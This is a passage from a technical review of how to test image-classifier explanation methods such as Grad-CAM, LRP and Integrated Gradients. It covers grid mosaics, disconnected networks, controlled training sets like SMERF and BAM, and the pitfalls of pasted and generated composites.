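Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, had the same problem with a similar test. Their mosaics contain two photographs of the class being explained and two of other classes, so the uniform baseline is 0.5. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM's heatmap for "peacock" scored 0.82. In another it scored 0.49, and some of the importance fell on an iguana's round jowl scale, which resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. Arias-Duart and colleagues use low scores like this to look for biases in the classifier. The classifier could plausibly have used the scale as evidence for "peacock", but inferring this from the heatmap assumes that Grad-CAM was right, which is what the mosaics were meant to test.

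Scores on the Grid Pointing Game also depend on a property of the classifier that cannot be seen in its predictions. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze a trained network and added a new final layer. Adding the same set of numbers to every class's weights in that layer shifts all the logits for an image equally, so the probabilities do not change. In their example, the heatmaps for two such layers scored 65.7% and 11.9%, even though the predictions were identical and a confidence threshold therefore could not distinguish the two classifiers.

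The usual training objective, cross-entropy, does not distinguish them either. Gairola and colleagues therefore also trained final layers with binary cross-entropy, which is computed separately for each class and penalises a high logit for an absent class even when the correct class has a higher one. They tested the effect on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer by fixed rules. On one ResNet-50, the change of objective raised LRP's grid score from 52% to 92%. The explanation method and the rest of the network were the same, so a score of 52% would have been a poor reason to reject LRP.

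The assumption still holds often enough for the average score to be informative. On mosaics of cats and dogs, Arias-Duart and colleagues measured an average score of 0.94 for Grad-CAM with a trained VGG16 and 0.49 with a VGG16 with random weights. Böhle and colleagues argue that comparisons between methods are fair because every method explains the same classifier on the same images. But the comparison can still be unfair, because a method that correctly finds evidence in a neighbouring cell will score lower than one that misses it.

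### Training the classifier to rely on chosen objects

A tester can be surer which regions a classifier uses by deciding what it learns. Kim and colleagues, who described the baseball-bat problem, built a test called SMERF for this purpose. Its pictures are 64 pixels square and contain up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels, and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter stands for the bat, and the boxes stand for the hitter and the glove. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 combinations that they call buckets.

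They then chose seven rules for labelling the pictures and trained a separate small network on each. Two rules are simple because they depend on a single object. Under one of these, the label is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. The other five rules are complex because they involve several objects. One gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. Under another, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present and on the letter otherwise.

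The positions of the objects are random. Kim and colleagues trained each network on 16,000 to 150,000 pictures and tested it on new pictures from every bucket. Some buckets differ in only one object, so correct answers across all of them are evidence that the network follows the rule. Accuracy was 100% in every bucket under the simple rules. Under the complex rules, it was usually close to 100%, but it was 90% in the worst bucket.

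They scored each heatmap by the share of its importance that fell on the relevant objects. They counted a share above 0.5 as a success, and a heatmap that gave more importance to the irrelevant objects than to the relevant ones as a failure. They tested 15 methods and variants, including Grad-CAM, LRP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the picture changes gradually from a blank image to the real one. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image.

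Under the simple rules, all methods averaged above 0.5 except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the picture), Deconvolution and Guided Backprop. Adding an irrelevant object still drew importance away from the relevant one. One variant of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed under both simple rules in every bucket that had both relevant and irrelevant objects.

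Every method did worse under the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached an average of 0.5, and Grad-CAM fell further. Only a variant of LRP succeeded in all the buckets of a complex rule, and it did so for just one rule. The heatmaps also looked similar across rules, with nearly every object highlighted, so someone who did not know the rule could hardly have worked it out from them.

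Part of Grad-CAM's larger drop may have a simpler cause, the coarseness of its maps. The networks for the complex rules had a fourth convolutional layer, and each layer halved the width of the maps, so one cell of the last map corresponds to a block about 16 pixels wide. A single bright cell would cover some 256 pixels, of which the large box can fill only 100. Grad-CAM could then score below 0.5 even if it highlighted the best cell. This does not explain the losses of methods that work at the pixel level.

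It can be hard to say which objects a classifier uses. Under one complex rule, the small box matters only if the large box is present. When a picture has the large box and the letter B but no small box, the correct label is 0, and Kim and colleagues expect the heatmap to highlight only the large box. Thirteen of the 15 methods had their lowest score on this bucket, and most highlighted the letter more than the large box.

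Those heatmaps may be less wrong than their scores suggest. The letter B would make the label 1 if the large box were absent, so the network has to detect the letter in some pictures and override it in others. If it does this imperfectly, changing B to A could still change the logit, which the heatmaps explain, without changing the predicted label. Correct labels therefore show only that the letter does not decide the answer in this bucket.

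Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The retrained networks still got 93% to 99% of labels right, depending on the rule. On black backgrounds with simple rules, some methods scored above 0.5 even in their worst bucket, but on stadium backgrounds every method's worst score was far below 0.5. Complex rules lowered the scores further. Random noise in the background also lowered them, but less than the stadiums did. Kim and colleagues therefore treat results on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit on how well the methods can do with realistic pictures. However, some of the background highlighting could be correct, because a network that is wrong on 7% of pictures may sometimes be reacting to the stadium.

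Controlled training can also fail outright. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data but used only the objects at the edge. A test that required heatmaps to highlight the central objects as well would have marked correct heatmaps as wrong. SMERF's comparisons between buckets guard against this better than a single accuracy figure, if the buckets separate all the cues the network might use.

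A classifier can also make the opposite error and respond to something that carries no information. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) used pictures with a handwritten digit in one block and an uninformative square in another. Gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while gradients of networks trained to resist small adversarial changes highlighted only the digit. The labels were the same in both cases, so they could not have predicted this difference on their own.

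In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues set all of a network's weights by hand instead of training it. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour. They know exactly what it uses, but a network designed to count colours is very different from one that recognises dogs. BAM, a set of composites with objects pasted into scenes, relies on controlled training.

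### Cutting the connections

Removing connections makes it certain which regions an ordinary trained classifier can use. Zeroing weights and retraining achieved this in the masked VGG network, but would not work on a ResNet. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele introduced a method that needs no retraining and also works on ResNets. They extended it in the 2023 study.

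Their strictest version is DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". The tester starts with four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid but passes each one through the convolutional layers separately, so no filter covers parts of two photographs. Each cell gets its own classification head, a copy of the final layers that turn activation maps into logits. The head for the top-left cell receives only the maps from the top-left photograph, so the other three cannot affect its logits.

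To make a heatmap, the tester explains a logit from one head but gives the explanation method the maps of all four cells, laid out as a grid. The weights from the other three cells to this head are zero, but the filters still respond to the photographs in those cells, so a faulty method could highlight those cells.

DiPart ("partially disconnected") changes only the averaging step after the convolutional layers, which still process the whole grid together, as in the Grid Pointing Game. Each head averages the outputs whose receptive fields are centred over its own cell. A head can still pick up information from a neighbouring photograph where those fields cross the border.

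DiPart is closer to how networks normally run, but it doesn't guarantee that neighbouring photographs can't influence a head. ResNet-50's receptive fields are 483 pixels wide and the grids are only 448 pixels across, so much of every neighbouring photograph could in principle have an influence. However, Rao and colleagues found similar scores on DiFull and DiPart, and importance leaked into only a narrow strip along the border. This fits the fact that pixels far from the centre of a receptive field usually have little influence.

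### How the methods compare at the same layer

Rao and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods, mainly on VGG19 and ResNet-152, and found similar results on five other networks. Each method produced 2,000 heatmaps per network in each of the three settings. For the Grid Pointing Game, they used 500 grids, each with four different classes, and made each cell the target once. For DiFull and DiPart, they used 1,000 grids in which the top-left and bottom-right photographs shared a class, and made each of those two corners the target once.

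The repeated class, like the second animal in STACK-MIX, is there to catch methods that highlight anything related to the class.

The study also corrected an unfair comparison. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the step from the final activation maps to the logit. They usually apply gradient methods to the pixels, so those methods have to explain the whole network. Rao and colleagues split each network in two, treated the first part as fixed preprocessing, and explained the logit in terms of that part's output. They moved the split to test every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

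The table summarises the results for six of the methods. Input × Gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, and RISE covers random parts of the picture and gives more importance to parts that were visible when the class score was high.

| Method | Grid game, at the input | Grid game, at the last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient | Noisy, close to the uniform baseline | About as good as Grad-CAM | Near perfect at every layer |
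| LRP, with well-chosen rules | Good | Good | Near perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Highlights both copies of the class at the last layer |
| Occlusion | Good on about half the grids | Good | Near perfect, slightly lower at later layers |
| RISE | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over gradient methods therefore came from the layer rather than the method. At the last convolutional layer, the gap between Grad-CAM and both Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient almost disappears. At the input, Grad-CAM and most related methods respond to edges all over the grid.

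### Why Grad-CAM and gradient methods trade places

Grad-CAM does well on the Grid Pointing Game because the four images in each grid show different classes. Filters in the last layer respond to fairly specific things, so those with large weights for "tabby cat" respond mostly in the cat's cell. Grad-CAM applies a single weight to each filter's whole map, but this has little effect on the other cells when the map is already near zero there.

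DiFull removes that help by repeating the class. Suppose a filter responds equally to the cats in the two corners and not at all to the other photographs. Its gradient is positive only in the top-left cell, but Grad-CAM applies the filter's single weight to both cats. Half the importance goes to a cat that cannot affect the logit, so the score is 0.5. Layer-CAM, a related method, avoids this problem by keeping a separate gradient for each position.

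In an unmodified ResNet, Grad-CAM does not have this fault at the last layer, because every position there has the same gradient. Grad-CAM fails under DiFull because the disconnected cells get a gradient of zero, so the gradient differs between positions. The test shows what Grad-CAM would do if a classifier ignored part of the picture at that stage, which an ordinary ResNet does not do. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that typical networks don't contain DiFull's construction, but they think the failure could matter in practice when a model learns to base its decisions on one fixed area of the image.

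Gradient methods are near perfect on DiFull because disconnected pixels have a gradient of zero, which is also why HiResCAM scored 0 in the dead zone. Their scores drop slightly at later layers because enlarging the coarse heatmap blurs it across the border between cells.

On the Grid Pointing Game, every pixel is connected to the classifier's output, and gradients at the input are noisy and mix positive and negative values. The localisation score counts only the positive ones. Suppose the matching cell contains contributions of +60 and −50, and each of the other three cells contains +50 and −50. Only the matching cell makes a net contribution, but the score is 60/210, or 0.29, barely above the uniform baseline of 0.25.

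If this is the cause, blurring the heatmap should help, because neighbouring positive and negative values would cancel. Rao and colleagues tried this on VGG19. With enough blurring, Integrated Gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, despite explaining the whole network. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores across grids also rose from 0.30 to as much as 0.78, which means they tended more to do well on the same grids.

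Blurring did not help Input × Gradient on ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspect the reason is batch normalisation, a step that recentres activations around zero and can flip the sign of a contribution. They tested a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, and blurring did not consistently help there either. Blurring also has a drawback on DiFull, where it spreads some importance into disconnected cells.

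### Passing the test while finding little

A perfect score on DiFull, like a score of 0 in the dead zone, means only that a heatmap assigns no positive importance to places that cannot affect the output. The plain gradient, for example, scores almost perfectly on DiFull but close to the uniform baseline on the Grid Pointing Game at the input. Rao and colleagues therefore describe a high DiFull score as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

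Disconnection can therefore prove that a method highlights regions falsely, but not that it finds the true evidence. The Grid Pointing Game gives some information about that, since a method has to find more positive evidence in one cell than in the others. Neither test measures where in the correct cell the importance falls, so a heatmap that highlights the carpet under the cat gets the same score as one that highlights the cat's ears, whichever the classifier used.

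Whether a method passes can also depend on how the network is written. Rao and colleagues added a layer with two extra neurons to a DiFull network. One neuron sums the activations from the disconnected cells, and the other computes the negative of that sum. The next layer adds the two, so they cancel and every logit stays the same. But the version of LRP that had scored almost perfectly follows only positive contributions, so it followed one neuron, ignored the other, and shifted nearly all the importance to photographs that had no influence on the result.

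Few people would build such a network by accident, but it shows that LRP's good result depends on applying particular rules to a particular arrangement of layers. LRP was also sensitive to how strongly it was set to favour positive contributions. At low settings, it did poorly on the Grid Pointing Game, especially at the input.

### Checking by replacing a region

Whatever the reason for believing that the classifier cannot use a region, the tester can check it directly by recording the logit, replacing the region, running the classifier again, and comparing the two logits. With the masked VGG network, replacing pixel rows 171 to 224 should leave all 1,000 logits unchanged, apart from tiny rounding differences. Replacing rows 155 to 170 should sometimes change them. If it never does, the border of the usable region may not be where the tester thinks it is.

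The comparison should use logits rather than the predicted label or probabilities, because the heatmap is supposed to explain a logit. A logit can change a lot without changing the label, and probabilities stay the same when all the logits rise by the same amount.

It also helps to try several replacements. A black rectangle alone is a weak choice, because the region may have contained little to begin with. Another object of the same or a similar class is more likely to reveal a connection. A change in the logit proves that the region has an effect, but an unchanged logit is weaker evidence, because a different replacement might have changed it. Showing that a region can never matter therefore still requires an argument from the network's structure.

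The check can catch mistakes that are easy to make in code. If the software resizes a composite after the tester has assembled it, pixels near the border blend, and some of the supposedly unused photograph ends up on the wrong side. In DiFull, the software may process the four photographs as one batch. If batch normalisation is still in training mode, it rescales each photograph's activations using the others, so the photographs affect one another even though no filter crosses a border.

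Replacing a region is a useful check, but blanking it does not disconnect it from the classifier. Rao and colleagues point out that a patch of zeros can still influence the classifier through its shape and position. If a tester paints a dog black, the classifier can still respond to the black shape, so the tester cannot assume that part of the picture is unused.

For the Grid Pointing Game and SMERF, the logit will rarely stay exactly the same, so the size of the change matters. In SMERF, the tester can swap the letter while leaving the boxes in place, then compare the change in the logit with the change from removing a relevant box. If removing the box moves the logit by 4 and swapping the letter moves it by 0.1, it is reasonable to treat the letter as irrelevant. In the grid with two dog breeds, the tester can replace the second dog with several unrelated photographs. If the logit for the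 first breed falls each time, the second dog was raising it, and the heatmap that highlighted both dogs was scored too low.

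## Building composites by cutting and pasting

Disconnecting a region guarantees that the classifier cannot use it, but a heatmap test also needs pictures with suitable objects in the right places. To make a composite, a tester chooses classes, selects photographs, fixes the layout, cuts and joins the pieces, inspects the result and records which photograph each pixel came from. The cutting takes a few lines of code, and most mistakes come from the choices made in the other steps.

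### From classes to a position mask

Which classes to combine depends on why some regions should be irrelevant. If the tester has cut the connections, both objects should belong to the same class, as in STACK-MIX. If the classifier can still use the whole picture, the classes should look as different as possible. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, made one set of mosaics from tabby cats and sports cars, and another from two similar breeds, the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. The share of positive importance on the right photographs was significantly lower for the dogs. The paper also reports how stable the ranking of explanation methods was from one mosaic to the next, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance. With ResNet-50, the cats and cars scored 0.88, and mosaics drawn from all of ImageNet scored 0.71.

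The tester then selects photographs that the classifier recognises on their own, preferably ones it did not train on. Cut-out objects need stricter rules. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on COCO objects pasted onto new backgrounds. Li used only objects that were at least 96 pixels long and whose bounding boxes were clear of the photograph's edges. The second rule excludes most animals and vehicles that the frame cuts off. Each background was a square with no annotated objects, and one material, such as grass or sea, covered at least 90% of its pixels.

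The next step is the layout, which sets the position and size of each piece. Positions should be random where the network allows it. Arias-Duart and colleagues tried all six ways to place two cat photographs and two dog photographs in a 2 by 2 grid. Grad-CAM tended to score higher when the cats were next to each other, especially in the top row. Fresz and colleagues found a different position effect in B-cos networks, which are built to produce their own heatmaps. Those heatmaps highlighted the top left corner, so a fixed layout would have unfairly raised or lowered their scores.

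Cutting a rectangle only means copying pixels. To paste an object along its outline, Li gives each pixel a mask level $a$ between 0 and 255 and computes

$$p = \frac{a\,u + (255-a)\,v}{255}$$

where $u$ is the pixel's value in the object's photograph and $v$ its value in the background. Inside the object $a$ is 255 and outside it is 0. Values in between occur along the outline and soften it slightly.

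Photographs should be resized before they are joined. The file format also matters because JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the join in a STACK-MIX composite, between pixel rows 170 and 171, falls inside the blocks that cover rows 169 to 176. Saving the composite as a JPEG would let the lower photograph slightly alter rows 169 and 170, which the classifier can use. A lossless format such as PNG avoids this.

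A person should then check each composite for missing or unexpected objects. The saved mask should record which photograph each pixel came from and, separately, which pixels show the object, because the area taken from a photograph can be very different from the area the object covers.

### What each layout controls

| Layout | What the tester controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal strips | The join can follow the edge of a dead zone exactly | Strips often cut through the object |
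| Grid of whole photographs | Every object keeps its surroundings, and all cells have the same area | Neighbouring photographs may contain evidence for the same class |
| Random CutMix rectangles | Position and area vary widely | The rectangle may miss its own object or cover the other one |
| Cut-out objects in scenes | Object, size, position and background can each change separately | The object loses its surroundings and gains an artificial outline |

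Strips suit a network with a dead zone, and grids suit DiFull, which processes each photograph separately. Cut-out objects are best for testing whether the background matters, because the tester can put the same dog in a forest and then in a bedroom.

Random rectangles are the riskiest. Suppose a dog photograph and a cat photograph are both 224 pixels square, and CutMix draws $\lambda = 0.75$. The rectangle is then 112 pixels square. Say it lands on columns 101 to 212 and rows 13 to 124, and suppose the animals' boxes are as follows:

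- The dog occupies columns 110 to 200 and rows 20 to 130 of its photograph.
- The cat occupies columns 20 to 110 and rows 110 to 209 of its photograph.

The rectangle contains only 10 columns and 15 rows of the cat's box, or 150 of its 9,100 pixels (less than 2%). The rest of the rectangle might be sofa. It also hides 95% of the dog's box, leaving only the bottom six rows visible. The composite is labeled 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat but shows almost nothing of either animal.

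A test that used the rectangle as the correct location for "cat" would give a heatmap credit for highlighting the sofa. Moving the rectangle to columns 9 to 120 and rows 104 to 215 would include the whole cat and hide only 3% of the dog's box. A tester with object boxes can keep drawing rectangles until one contains nearly all of one object and covers little of the other. Without boxes, a grid of whole photographs is safer.

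### Focus mosaics

Arias-Duart and colleagues build mosaics that need no bounding boxes, and use them to score explanations with a measure called Focus. Each mosaic consists of four photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, so it is 448 pixels across and every object keeps the scale the classifier was trained on. Current versions of AlexNet and VGG16 have a pooling layer that adjusts to the larger input.

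In *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) review 16 ways of building image tests with known answers. They point out that mosaics work with any dataset and don't require retraining the model. This is an advantage because testers can examine the classifier people use instead of one trained for the test.

Arias-Duart and colleagues compared six explanation methods on three networks and four image collections, for 12 combinations in all. Grad-CAM had the highest average in eight combinations, LRP in three and LIME in one. Grad-CAM's averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across all 12. LIME hides regions of the picture and fits a simple model to the changes in the class score. Because it is slow, they tested it on only six combinations. SmoothGrad's averages stayed between 0.50 and 0.58, close to the uniform baseline of 0.5, and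 those of Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.50 to 0.69.

Part of this gap probably arises because Grad-CAM computed attributions for the last convolutional layer, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients computed them for the pixels. Grad-CAM's high scores also depend on what the classifier has learned, since randomising only the top layer of a trained network lowered its average score to about 0.5.

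A low score can also come from the choice of photograph. In one mosaic, Grad-CAM's heatmap for "classroom" scored 0.60, and a classroom photograph with no tables seemed to provide the classifier with little evidence for that class. In another mosaic of the same two classes, the heatmap for "classroom" scored 0.85. Checking how strongly the classifier responds to each photograph on its own would catch many of these cases.

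### BAM: the same picture for two classifiers

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, use cut-out objects and two classifiers. Their dataset, BAM, combines 10 kinds of object from COCO with 10 kinds of scene from MiniPlaces, a collection of photographs of places. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene and pasted it at a random location. Each pairing of object and scene has 1,000 pictures, 100,000 in all, so knowing that a picture contains a dog doesn't help predict whether the scene is a bedroom. They left out scenes that already contained any of the 10 kinds of object.

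One ResNet-50 learned to name the object and another learned to name the scene. Yang and Kim checked what each relied on by removing parts of the pictures:

| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full composites | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Objects on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scenes without the pasted objects | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With 10 classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. For an image of a dog in a bamboo forest, a heatmap should give the dog much more importance when explaining the object classifier than when explaining the scene classifier.

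Yang and Kim call the difference in average importance the model contrast score. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of any heatmap method. TCAV did slightly better, but it gives one number for a whole concept, such as "dog", so it cannot show where in an image the evidence is.

They also trained a series of scene classifiers in which the dog was a steadily less reliable clue to the scene. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all 10 kinds of scene, removing them lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The importance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog fell along with these losses. Guided Backprop's explanations barely changed and still outlined the dog.

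A second measure uses only the scene classifier and counts how often a method gives the pasted object less importance than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this measure and on a third, for which Yang and Kim added a dog-like patch and adjusted it until it hardly changed the logits. In over 80% of the pictures, most other methods gave the area much more importance with the patch than without it.

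The third result is less damaging than it seems, because a patch that leaves the logits unchanged may still affect the classifier by supplying evidence that replaces what it disturbed. The contrast between the two classifiers is more convincing, since removing the objects or scenes changed accuracy sharply.

BAM trains its classifiers on composites, so test images with pasted objects resemble their training data. This makes the test fairer to the explanation methods, but the results may not carry over to classifiers trained only on ordinary photographs. BAM also shows only whether an object should matter more to one classifier than to the other, not how much it should matter.

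### Seams

The filters in a convolutional network respond to edges, and the join between two photographs is often a sharp edge. If a heatmap has a bright line along the join, and the line remains when the tester changes both photographs, the join itself is probably the cause.

Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that only the border pixels in a mosaic, and the few activations they cause, differ from what the classifier saw in training. This is roughly right, but "few" understates the number in deep layers, because every receptive field in ResNet-50's last layer is wide enough to contain a seam.

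A simple control is to cut one photograph in two and rejoin the halves. If any pixel differs from the original, the software has altered the image by mistake. The tester can then make a cut that misses the object and mirror one half. This creates a seam without adding another class, so a new bright line in the heatmap must come from the edit.

Li did something similar with cut-out objects, pasting each one back onto its own surroundings after an extra crop and resize. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 pictures changed by more than eight. Of the 20 classifiers in the half used for evaluation, 18 passed on one set of photographs but only 14 on another. Pasting can therefore affect a classifier even when the object and background stay the same.

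Li's check measures only the net change in the number of right answers, so the classifier would pass even if pasting turned 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. A heatmap test should compare the logits picture by picture, because each heatmap explains one logit for one picture.

Moving the join is another control. If the join moves 16 pixels and a bright band moves with it, the join is causing the band. On the masked VGG network, the join should move down, because moving it up would put part of the second photograph where the classifier can use it.

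Blending softens the edge of a pasted object. Li blurred the objects' masks in one experiment and trimmed them by a pixel in another. The accuracy lost on the hardest combinations of object and background hardly changed, going from 6.5 to 6.2 percentage points with blurring and from 6.6 to 6.8 with trimming. The details of the outline therefore had little effect on accuracy, although they could still affect a heatmap.

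More elaborate blending can introduce new problems. Gradient-domain cloning, also called Poisson blending, keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels in the pasted piece but shifts its colours to match the background at the border. This can change the whole object's colour, which may be part of the evidence for its class. The seam can also remain visible, as *HarmoniDiff-RS* (2026) shows for satellite composites.

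*BOOTPLACE* (2025) instead uses a generative model to repaint a band around each object pasted into a street scene, which reduces the seam and adds natural-looking shadows. The repainted pixels come from neither photograph, so they need their own label in the mask.

In a disconnected test, all blending has to stay on the unused side of the border. Otherwise the hidden object's colours leak into pixels that affect the score.

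### Cropped, badly scaled and badly lit objects

Cropping an object may remove the part the classifier relies on. A low logit for the piece alone, when the complete photograph gets a high one, is a sign of this. The tester can require the piece to contain most of the object's box and discard composites where the logit drops sharply. None of this applies to the lower strip of a STACK-MIX composite, which the classifier cannot use.

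Changing an object's size can also affect the result. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, edited COCO photographs and ran five object detectors, networks that find objects and draw boxes around them. Shrinking an object within its own scene raised the number of missed objects by 106% on average, while enlarging it lowered the number by 8.5%. A tester can check for this effect by resizing the object in its original surroundings before moving it. If the logit already falls there, the new background did not cause that drop. Li keeps scale constant across backgrounds by making the longer side of every object 134 pixels in a 224-pixel picture.

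An object's position can affect a model's output even when the scene stays the same. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that rate how well a caption fits a picture. Moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right changed the ratings by about 7 to 9%, although people nearly always judged both versions equally good. The effect remained after Agarwal and colleagues removed the pictures with the worst editing marks. These systems are not classifiers, but the result is another reason to vary positions.

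Lighting is harder to control. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatched light direction, shadows and colour among the known faults of pasted objects, along with wrong scale and perspective. People can spot a dog lit from the left in a scene lit from the right, but it is hard to tell whether a classifier reacts to the mismatch. The tester can check by adjusting the object's brightness and colour to match the scene, then comparing the logits before and after. If they change a lot, it is better to choose photographs with similar light. Adjusting brightness and colour does not correct the direction of shadows.

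### Missing surroundings and lost confidence

Current classifiers can still fail to recognise an object when its background changes. In the table below, Li compares accuracy on each background with accuracy on plain grey, averaged over 20 classifiers that had to choose among eight kinds of object.

| Object | Background | Change from grey, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Clouds | −4.2 |
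| Airplane | Building | −51.3 |
| Truck | Sky | −0.5 |
| Truck | Sea | −21.4 |
| Dog | Building | −2.1 |

Unfamiliarity does not explain all of this. Only 2% of COCO's truck photographs show the sea, but 37% of its airplane photographs include a building. Walls and windows may make an airplane's outline harder to pick out. Accuracy on the dogs was high probably partly because any of 118 ImageNet classes counted as correct, whereas only one did for airplanes.

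Stronger classifiers' scores generally fell less when objects were paired with difficult backgrounds. Li chose the pairing of objects and backgrounds that was hardest for one half of the 40 classifiers and tested the other half on new photographs. MobileNetV3-Small, the weakest of the tested half on ImageNet, scored 8.5 percentage points lower than on random pairings. EVA Giant, the strongest, scored 4.6 points lower.

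Detectors tend to miss pasted objects rather than mistake them for something else. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with other real scenes, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false detections fell. They found the same pattern in unedited photographs of objects in unusual settings, so editing alone cannot be the cause.

If the classifier misses a pasted object, it has little evidence for a heatmap to highlight, so an empty or scattered heatmap may be correct. The grey background is a control that helps explain a miss. If the object's logit is low on grey, the classifier relies on the object's usual surroundings or the cutting damaged the object. If the logit is high on grey but low in the scene, the new background is interfering.

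A classifier normally loses some confidence on a grid, even when the pieces are perfect. A ResNet averages its final activations over all positions, and each photograph in a 2 by 2 mosaic fills only a quarter of them. If a cat photograph has a "tabby cat" logit of 20 on its own and the other three photographs contribute about zero, the logit for the mosaic is roughly 5. The other classes also take up some of the probability.

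Requiring 0.99 confidence for the whole mosaic would therefore reject many good composites. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to each photograph alone, as Rao and colleagues did, and then check that the logit falls when something else replaces the object in the mosaic. Either filter biases the test towards easy pictures, so the tester should report how many it removed.

### Classifiers trained on mixed images

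Composites should be less unusual inputs for a classifier trained with CutMix, because its training images contained many seams. But this training may also make its heatmaps less faithful. *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Won, Bae and Kim, 2023) used five explanation methods to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions trained on mixed images.

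The CutMix version was more accurate on ImageNet, but its average share of importance inside the object's box was 0.500, compared with 0.559 for the ordinary network. The drop varied by explanation method. Guided Backprop fell from 0.651 to 0.485, Grad-CAM fell only from 0.549 to 0.521, and SmoothGrad hardly fell at all. A lower share could also mean that the classifier really was using more of the background.

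Won and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness separately. They blanked out parts of each picture, starting with those the heatmap marked as least important. If the heatmap is right, the classifier's confidence should fall slowly. Networks trained on mixed images also withstand random blanking better, so Won and colleagues subtracted the result for blanking in random order. The resulting score was 52.1 for the ordinary network and 46.2 for the CutMix one. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, a different network's score fell from 27.5 to 15.7 with CutMix.

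Mixed labels seem to lower the faithfulness score more than mixed pictures do. Won and colleagues tested the two separately for Mixup, which overlays two whole photographs instead of pasting a rectangle. On ImageNet, mixing only the pictures gave 51.1, and mixing only the labels gave 45.7. Part of this difference may reflect confidence rather than faithfulness, because mixed labels teach a network to give less extreme probabilities, which limits the gap between the two blanking curves. Mixing does not always lower the score, since RecursiveMix, a variant of CutMix, scored 52.6, about the same as the ordinary network.

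In CutMix training, the composite with the rectangle full of sofa would be labeled 0.25 cat, even though it contains almost no cat. A network trained on many such examples may learn to treat furniture as weak evidence for cats. If so, a heatmap that highlights the sofa is accurate, but it will score poorly on a test that measures how well heatmaps highlight the cat.

Won and colleagues show a similar difficulty on BAM. A scene classifier trained with Mixup named the scene correctly, but its Grad-CAM heatmap concentrated on the pasted object. The heatmap could be wrong, or Mixup could have changed what the classifier uses, and they show too few examples to tell which.

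A tester should therefore report how the classifier was trained and, if possible, run the same composites through a version trained without mixing. If every explanation method scores lower on the CutMix-trained version, the classifier is a more likely cause than any one method. On a network with a dead zone, training does not change the correct answer.

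## Generating scenes with objects in chosen positions

Generated scenes usually avoid the seams and mismatched lighting of composites, but the tester has less control over where the objects appear. The loss of control depends on the technique. Text prompts specify positions only loosely, and bounding boxes specify them more closely. Inpainting can confine a change to a marked area, and 3D rendering gives the exact outline of every object.

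### Describing the position in words

The easiest technique is to describe the layout in the prompt, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did for STACK-GEN. The prompt guides the generator at every step, but nothing ties the words "on top of" to particular pixels, so this technique doesn't produce a position mask.

Image models often put things in the wrong place. *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for 23 models on 1,230 prompts of about 60 words, each with ten requirements. A model that can read images answered a multiple-choice question about each requirement. On questions about position, ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 scored 57.2%, Google's Nano Banana 55.5% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 53.3%. DALL·E 3, the generator behind STACK-GEN, scored 41.5%, and random answers scored 19.8%. No model scored above 33.8% on questions about one object partly hiding another,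 which is common when animals are stacked.

A tester with a short prompt would probably get better results than this, because one requirement is easier to meet than ten at once. The judging model also made some of the errors. Its balanced accuracy against human answers was only 76.5% on the group of questions that includes position. The three top-scoring generators date from 2025, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones.

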